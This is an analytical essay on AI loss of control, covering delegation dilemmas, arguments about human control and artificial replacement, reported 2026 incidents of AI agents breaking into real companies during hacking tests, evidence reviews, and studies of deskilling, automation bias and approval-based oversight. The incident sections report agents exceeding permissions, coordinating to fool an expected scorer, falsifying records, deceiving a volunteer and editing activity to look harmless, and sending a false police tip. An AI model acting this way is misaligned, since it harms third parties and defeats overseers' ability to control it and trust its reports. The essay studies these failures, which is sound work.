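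Suppose a town of 1,000 households has a medical practice that will close if fewer than 400 of them are patients. Switching to an AI service would save each household $300 a year, but having a human doctor available in case the AI fails is worth $500 a year to each. One household's choice almost never decides whether the practice survives, so each saves $300 by leaving, whatever the others do. They all leave, the practice closes, and each household is $200 a year worse off by its own valuation. The first households to switch could have gone back while the practice was open, but once it closed, none could.

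People's ability to take back a decision they have delegated to AI depends partly on what others do, so checking each act of delegation separately isn't enough. Competition makes this worse, because a firm may hand over its decisions only to keep up with rivals, in which case it has hardly chosen freely.

But the argument doesn't show that the total must be bad. The households could vote for a small levy to keep the practice open, as many towns subsidise buses that most residents seldom take. People in rich countries already rely on strangers for nearly all their food and clothing, and few feel less free because they can't make their own. That dependence is tolerable largely because the strangers are numerous, compete with one another and need things in return. Delegation to AI would be riskier the more it depended on a few companies, and riskiest if towns also relied on AI to tell them when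 a levy was needed.

### Whether human control is always good

In 2022, Sven Nyholm questioned part of the assumption underlying the argument so far, that people are better off in control. As Chin and colleagues summarise him, control can be direct or indirect and more or less robust, and it isn't always good. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery. Nyholm argued that the more closely robots resemble human beings, the more troubling it becomes to want complete control over them, at least because of what that wish represents.

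Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is desirable. This compromise leaves open which controls people should give up. Being able to switch off a system that runs a power grid protects millions of people, while making a humanlike machine grovel protects nobody. If AI systems turned out to have experiences that mattered morally, people would have a strong reason to stop humiliating them and some reason to switch them off sparingly, but they could hardly be obliged to leave a dangerous system running.

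Nyholm's point also concerns control over AI, whereas autonomy is control over one's own life. People govern themselves without controlling their neighbours, but neighbours are roughly equal in strength and live under the same law. A person with a much stronger neighbour would want some guarantee against interference, and the most obvious guarantee is a measure of control over that neighbour.

Derek Shiller went much further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so without sacrificing much themselves. It may become possible to create artificial beings with traits chosen to make their lives far better than human ones. Humans use up limited resources that these beings could use, so he concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the planet to them.

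The argument depends on artificial beings having lives that can go well or badly, which nobody yet knows how to check. If they had no experiences at all, humanity would have given up its future for nothing. Many people would also reject the first premise, because they care about the continuation of particular families, languages and places as well as about how much well-being the world contains. A generation that chose to be the last would also be choosing for all of humanity, including those who disagreed, and the choice would be irreversible, which was Mill's objection to voluntary slavery.

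Shiller's argument addresses the last step of Carlsmith's, the claim that losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe. It doesn't make an AI takeover less likely, and it could be sound even if the pessimistic forecasts came true. It also gives little reason to worry less about an accidental takeover. Shiller's successors are beings that people have deliberately designed to live well, whereas a system that seized power in pursuit of a goal left over from training might have a life not worth living, or no life at all.

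## Whether AI agents act against instructions when given real tools

The disagreement over whether to expect an AI takeover is largely about how AI agents behave when following a rule would keep them from completing their task. Until 2026 nearly all the evidence came from laboratory experiments. In February of that year the *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. By the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. One of these break-ins happened in January, before the report came out, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

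The tests measured hacking ability. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data (the "flag") on a computer and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They usually switch off the filters that stop the public version of the model from helping with cyberattacks. Because the testers had told these models to attack something, the relevant evidence is what else the models attacked, and why.

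### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and was told that any other method would count as a failure. This was impossible for perhaps 30–40% of the programs, which the test's designers hadn't intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

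These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

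Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers to their tasks, as Greenblatt (2026) recounts. Ajeya Cotra had assumed instead that they wanted to steal the answers, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route. Most of what they did next was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked and to fool it, and hundreds of them attacked a real company to get past the check they expected. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

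The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason for joining, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These numbers are approximate because an AI system sorted the agents into these groups and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

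Many agents recorded that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, objecting that it would manipulate a real person. But among agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

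At least 7% of the agents' records contained falsified entries, all small trials of a technique. The agents seem to have meant these for the scorer, since the investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to hide from people. However, a few agents gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions that would have misled anyone at Hugging Face who read them.

In the classic argument for takeover, agents gather resources and protect themselves. The agents in July gathered access that they had no permission to use. Self-protection is harder to find, because some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Several of them reasoned that they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. These sacrifices aren't reassuring, because agents that make them for each other can achieve things that none of them could alone. One researcher told the investigators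 that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this behavior.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say readers lost little of importance as a result. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

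### Claude's break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among records this review had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million records then found no others as serious. The security firm Irregular had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

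The four cases differ a good deal. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An internal Anthropic research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It stopped once it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

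Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from chosen points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown each piece of evidence separately, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

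In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case the least.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude appeared to think it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement, conceding that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. These findings are so far only Anthropic's own, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

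The finding about concealment doesn't extend to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the test's 43 runs. In the most serious case, which Techdirt quotes from the institute's account, an agent that nobody had asked to deceive people invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to approve malicious code for a public software project. When someone challenged it openly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

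The institute counted such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. Little can be inferred from this difference about how well Claude behaves, because the institute deliberately gave the model internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs probably offered none. The institute also counted a broader range of actions. Interpreting a rate of misbehaviour requires knowing how many real opportunities the model had to misbehave, which outsiders seldom know.

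Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but most people would probably still consider 30% too high to trust a model with access to their accounts.

### A false tip to the police, and the other companies

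*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required payment or authorisation, and got round limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effects. They matter because they also arose outside hacking tests, in tasks where nobody had told the model to attack anything.

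The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

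The site marked the message as spam, and no investigator received it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A slightly more convincing message might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for nearly twelve weeks nobody could have told them that an AI had sent it.

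Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That describes the paid data case well but fits the police tip less well, since no restriction blocked Claude there. Its instructions forbade it to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

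Google's case became public in September. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini models reached the open internet in May and got into three companies' servers during a test run by Irregular, the firm that had also built Anthropic's tests. The models reportedly took no information. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few leading developers with no known lapse of this kind. According to CNN, Meta had confirmed in August that one of its models hacked another company during testing. Google and Meta have published far less detail than is available on OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the models had identified their targets as real businesses.

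### Error or self-directed action?

The table classifies each event as error or self-directed action, depending mainly on whether the model recognised that it was exceeding its task. None of the events is malicious use, because nobody with harmful aims directed them.

| Event | Closest route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Self-directed action | Many agents recorded that the attack was outside their task |
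| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Self-directed action | The agent deceived real people, which nobody had asked it to do |
| Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Self-directed action, after an error by the testers | It continued despite strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Anthropic's research model breaks into a company | Error, with some doubt | It stopped on finding that the internet was real, but usually didn't stop in reruns |
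| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with the target's name | Error | It thought the company was part of the exercise, and didn't check |
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Unclear | Anthropic has not yet studied the case in depth |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | Error | Its instructions allowed forms, and it did its assigned task badly |
| Claude reaches restricted data | Self-directed action, on a small scale | It worked around a limit instead of stopping |
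| Gemini enters three companies' servers | Probably error | Public accounts blame the set-up of the test |
| A Meta model hacks a company | Unclear | Too little is public |

Several rows could change with more evidence. For example, if Opus 4.7 had half suspected that the company was outside the exercise, its failure to check would look less like a mistake and more like Mythos 5's refusal to acknowledge the evidence it had. People deceive themselves in the same way, and courts have long struggled to decide when someone who avoided learning a fact should be treated as having known it.

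### The word "rogue"

Journalists often described these agents as having "gone rogue". Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides more important issues, including the companies' conduct. He reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, at one point posing as its administrator, and that OpenAI seems to have known months before the public did.

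The events before the Hugging Face attack support this criticism. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests while it investigated. It repaired one weakness, erased the old messages and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were communicating again. OpenAI had just seen its isolation fail, but it launched tens of thousands of agents before making sure that the isolation worked.

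Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees the attack mainly as a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* (McKerchar), he argues that the security basics of the past three decades still determine how such cases turn out. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), likewise holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It also treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control. It appeared in July, probably too early to cover most of these cases.

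The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the agents' goals. Its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, published in September, calls the attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. It stresses that no human directed the individual steps. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it notes that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. Cotra went further in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

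The two readings are compatible because they explain different parts of what happened. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why nearly all of those that heard about the attack joined it, since people who could enter somewhere without permission usually don't. But agents with the same inclinations would have harmed nobody outside OpenAI if the isolation had held. The three conditions for active loss of control (ability, propensity and opportunity) were all present in July to some degree. Better security removes the opportunity only while it works, and more capable agents will be better at finding the gaps.

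The incident wasn't a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but luck helped, because most of the agents coordinating the attack had stopped running the day before, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The agents still went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems during the following week.

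Calling the agents "rogue" implies both that they broke the rules, which many of them did, and that they abandoned their task for some purpose of their own, for which there is no evidence. Axios noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had apparently stayed focused on their assigned tests. This is a good reason to drop the word, but only a limited reason to worry less. The classic argument is about systems that pursue a goal, even an assigned one, by means their makers would have forbidden, and many of these agents did so in pursuit of a test score.

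The choice of word also doesn't settle who is responsible. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites a child, whether the dog is vicious or merely excited. But with an AI agent, that kind of difference matters a great deal in deciding whether better restrictions will be enough.

### What the experiments had shown

The most systematic review of the earlier evidence appeared in October 2026, though it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues assessed how well 19 studies supported eight properties that might allow a power-seeking system to escape control. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

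A study with a serious failing on any of these counts was classed as "speculative", however striking its result. Studies with several lesser weaknesses could support rating a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and only mostly sound studies could support "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". No property received either "highly" rating.

Six of the eight came out as weakly plausible:

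- Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. It remains uncertain whether the models were really deceiving anyone to reach a goal or reproducing a pattern that an artificial prompt had suggested.
- Reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, rested on two studies that agreed. In one, models that had learned simple tricks went on to tamper with the reward itself, though rarely.
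- Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation each had evidence from only a few studies or narrow experiments.

Autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, was rated speculative because the two available studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible because the soundest study found evidence against it. Stricter scoring would lower that rating to highly implausible, and more generous scoring would raise it to weakly plausible.

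The reviewers' overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", describes how strong the evidence is, not how likely loss of control is. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured dramatic findings, so a more representative selection might have provided even weaker evidence.

The studies were weakest at showing whether their results would transfer to real use. None did this well, and for the most dangerous properties perhaps none can, because no responsible researcher would give a model a real chance to escape to see whether it would. The accidents of 2026 partly filled this gap, since they involved real companies, real software and, in the British test, real people. But nobody had designed them as experiments, records were incomplete, and the developers decided much of what outsiders could see.

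Including those cases would surely strengthen the evidence for reward hacking, since hundreds of agents went to great lengths to get a score they hadn't earned. The British case adds some evidence of deception. The Mythos 5 case makes situational awareness harder to judge, because the copy working on a task reasoned that a real system wasn't real, while separate copies could recognise that it was. None of the incidents is good evidence that a model would resist shutdown or set itself up permanently elsewhere.

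The review also leaves out passive loss of control, which studies of this kind could not detect.

### What would settle the question

Some agents with real tools act against instructions, particularly when their task is impossible. It is more important, and still uncertain, whether agents would do so in ordinary work, and whether any would do so for a purpose beyond the task. Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has ordered a cyberattack, but its October cases suggest that milder forms already occur there.

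An audit could answer the first part. Outside investigators would need a large random sample of what agents do with people's email, money and files when the rules are clear and the tasks can be done. If an audit of 10,000 tasks found no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. By Meta's figures, roughly 2.5 million people use its Muse agent daily. If each gave it one task a day, that rate would allow about 750 violations a day.

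Researchers could test the two camps' views by comparing agents that have reason to think someone is watching with agents that don't. If violations became rarer in both groups with each generation of models, the case for expecting an AI takeover would be much weaker. If they became rarer only among agents that expected an observer, developers would be training their models to avoid getting caught, as the classic argument predicts.

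In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This doesn't show what they would do in an environment they took to be real.

Inquiries into real incidents could help if they were more thorough than those of 2026. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have gone further in different circumstances. If investigators could trace the behaviour to a fault in training and fix it, the problem would look much more like ordinary engineering. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, although additional alignment training seemed to reduce it.

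Researchers could test whether agents have a purpose of their own by interrupting a simulated attack, telling the agents that the test is over and they have all passed, and leaving their access in place. Agents that wanted only the score would have no reason to continue. Any that kept collecting access would want something else, and repeated results like this would be the strongest evidence yet for the takeover view. The real attack ended without such a test. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, some of those still running decided to wait for it to come back, but they still had tasks to finish, so nobody learned what they would have done without a task.

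## Whether people keep control over what they delegate

Passive loss of control can happen when people stop checking a system's work or forget how to do it themselves, even if the AI never misbehaves. How seriously to take this risk depends on how readily people do either and whether they notice in time. Researchers have tested this on doctors and paid volunteers, in studies that usually lasted minutes or months. AI companies hold far larger records of how people use their products, but outsiders rarely see them.

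### Loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could therefore compare how well 19 doctors did without AI before and after they got used to having it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI afterwards.

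The drop was six percentage points, not about 6% as Bengio and colleagues report, which means the doctors lost about a fifth of their former detection rate. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could still explain the result. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

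The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way, and a Norwegian trial found no measurable loss or gain in skill after doctors had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after it was removed, which was not a significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate fell to 36.3% after it was removed, which was no better than at the start after allowing for differences between patients.

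This is good news, though three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. If so, they had little to lose when they stopped using it.

Using the software could be sensible even if the Polish result is right. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the software on and lose 6 with it off, patients as a group benefit as long as it is on for more than about 43% of examinations. But the clinic would also find it harder to refuse if the supplier tripled the price, because its doctors would now do worse without the software than they did before adopting it.

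The evidence that AI damages people's thinking in general is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking behaviour. The statistical analysis attributed the link to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool or another person. But participants assessed themselves, and the correlation could also arise because people who don't enjoy thinking hard use AI more.

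This research provides little evidence about people who learn a job with AI from the beginning. The Polish doctors already had decades of practice, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies. A child who always has AI help with essays might never learn to write them alone, and Bengio and colleagues single out education as a field where the long-term effects are especially important.

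### Missing a machine's mistakes

Automation bias predates chatbots. In aviation and monitoring jobs, people have overlooked problems that an automatic system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied the same tendency in 2,784 people who checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. They randomly varied three things:

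- whether a participant who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus

People who had to do the extra work of entering the right figure rejected fewer of the suggestions and let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence of automation bias, and it suggests that people accept a machine's answer to save themselves work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and they were no less accurate overall. They were right 68% of the time, against 66% for the others, although this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

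Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a clear effect. The second result is surprising, because Bengio and colleagues report other research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped how far people relied on it later. The participants' attitudes mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who thought well of it missed more errors and were less accurate. An organisation that asks its keenest AI users to check AI output may therefore be choosing people who are more likely to miss errors.

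Every participant in the experiment saw suggestions, so nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse with the tables alone. Someone who accepted every suggested figure would have scored 43% on the seven tables that counted. Most people did much better than that, so they were checking the suggestions, though not very well.

### Opinions that arrive with the text

People can also lose some control over what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour social media for some participants and criticise it for others.

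In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. An assistant critical of social media shifted opinion the other way. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, so they hadn't simply accepted every suggestion. Most considered the suggestions balanced, and even among people whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed the slant.

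The experiment covered a single topic on which few people have fixed views, the slant was deliberately strong, and participants took the survey minutes after writing. A follow-up that addresses the first limit, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the effect. The suggestions also changed more minds than prepared arguments that people only read, perhaps because people tend to believe what they have written.

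Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both projects, so a replication by another team would be valuable. It would also help to know whether the change lasts a month. Still, the failure of the warnings matters because it means someone can know about an influence and fail to resist it.

### Dependence in real conversations

Experiments can show that AI is able to distort people's judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary life. The best evidence on how often comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

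Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Some users, for example, believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

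Users generally asked for what Claude gave them, and few pushed back. Some had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending it, and came back dozens of times for the next one. Others asked Claude whether their partner was abusive and accepted its judgment.

These figures count conversations that could have led someone astray, and signs that a conversation actually had were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have done something that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it at once. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back to tell it. The classification is also rough, because although Claude's ratings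 were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, the scale had only four levels.

The problem may not correct itself. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were giving ratings. More worryingly, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so a company that gives users what they like may end up encouraging them to surrender their judgement. A thumbs-up records only what people like at the time, which they may not approve of a year later.

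Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI figures on emotional dependence, which show that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to it, or roughly a million people if it had 700 million users. The evidence on AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, is mixed. Some researchers found that heavy users were lonelier and saw other people less, others found that chatbots reduced loneliness, and one group found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Lonely people may also be more likely to use companions in the first place.

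### What people gain

A count of harmful conversations leaves out those that gave people more options, such as when a tenant learns that his landlord can't evict him. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI can make medicine and science easier to understand and can help people discuss divisive subjects constructively. Chatbots designed for mental health care are available at any hour and have produced small to moderate improvements in depression.

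The Norwegian trainees also found more polyps with AI, and they did no worse when they later worked without it. People seem to gain most when the tool adds to a judgement they still make themselves. The trainees still had to examine the bowel and decide what to remove, whereas the people who accepted Claude's messages with little or no change had left most of the decisions to it.

No study here compares gains and losses in autonomy for the same people, so it is impossible to say whether AI has so far made the average user more or less autonomous. Most conversations, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula, probably have no effect on autonomy.

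### Why approving every action may not be control

AI agents make the question more pressing because they act before anyone has time to reconsider. The usual safeguard is to require a person's permission for each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default, but many users change the settings. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises Anthropic's data from millions of interactions. People who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% by their 750th session. When it did ask, users said yes 93% of the time.

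Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people may keep more control than those numbers imply. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, the interruption rate rises from 5% among people who have used it about ten times to around 9% among experienced users. People seem to shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The agent typically works for only about 45 seconds at a stretch, though the very longest stretches now exceed 45 minutes.

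Watching an agent may well be a better form of control than approving each action, just as a driving instructor is more useful watching the student than approving every turn of the wheel. But the data can't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. They may also exaggerate how much trust grows with experience, since people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

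The 93% approval rate does not by itself show whether people are in control. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share. Judging control requires knowing how many of the harmful requests people refused.

People who approve an AI agent's requests would probably miss many harmful ones. Suppose a programmer's agent asks for permission 300 times a day, and checking a request properly takes a minute. Checking them all would take five hours, so she reads one in ten carefully and approves the rest at a glance. If one request in 1,500 would do some damage, she would face one harmful request per working week. On average, she would catch one every ten weeks and approve the other nine.

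She will come to believe that approving requests without reading them is fine, because thousands have gone through without trouble and some of the damage won't appear until much later. Her trust is a reasonable response to a good record, so it is hard to correct by telling her to be more vigilant. A more reliable agent would make this problem worse. If only one request in 15,000 were harmful, she would have even less reason to read them, and a harmful one would be even more likely to get through.

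People who review an AI agent's work are also under pressure to approve it quickly, because the agent is idle while it waits and colleagues who approve everything finish sooner. The officers who reviewed targets in Iran had very little time for each one, and a hasty approval could kill people.

Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge what they see. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of the errors that involved garbled digits, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. More time might not have helped them catch the second kind. If a reviewer approves a command without understanding it, the review has only delayed the command, even if the record shows that a human authorised it. If the Polish result applies to other work, reviewers who stop practising a job will also become worse at judging how a machine does it.

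Organisations can test whether their reviewers are really checking. Airports already run a similar test on security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and recording who notices. A benefits office could mix a few wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many its caseworkers catch. Bengio and colleagues mention such "reliance drills" for AI, and also suggest making people more accountable for decisions or varying their tasks to keep them alert. These measures all take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save, so a manager under pressure may drop them first.

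### What large companies say

If large companies saw lost human agency as a problem, some would presumably say so in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for such statements in 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 and a random sample of the next 900. Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks they searched for. It covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control.

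Only 4% of the top 100 companies acknowledged loss of human autonomy as a risk of AI, and all of those were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 100 companies sampled from the next 900 did. The resulting estimate for the top 1,000 is 0.4%, although the true share could be as high as about 3%. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, and 6% mentioned a risk related to loss of autonomy, that users may rely on AI too much or use it unsafely.

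A company can acknowledge a risk without guarding against it, or have safeguards it doesn't report. A bank, for example, may train its staff to question the software's credit decisions without mentioning it in an annual report. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to tell which risk it addressed. We therefore can't tell from the documents how many companies do anything specifically to protect human agency. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed when the researchers chose it in December 2025.

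The low figure is still informative. Discrimination is illegal in many countries and can lead to expensive lawsuits. But nobody can sue a company because its managers have forgotten how to manage without software, so companies face little outside pressure to watch for this loss of skill.

### From individuals to societies

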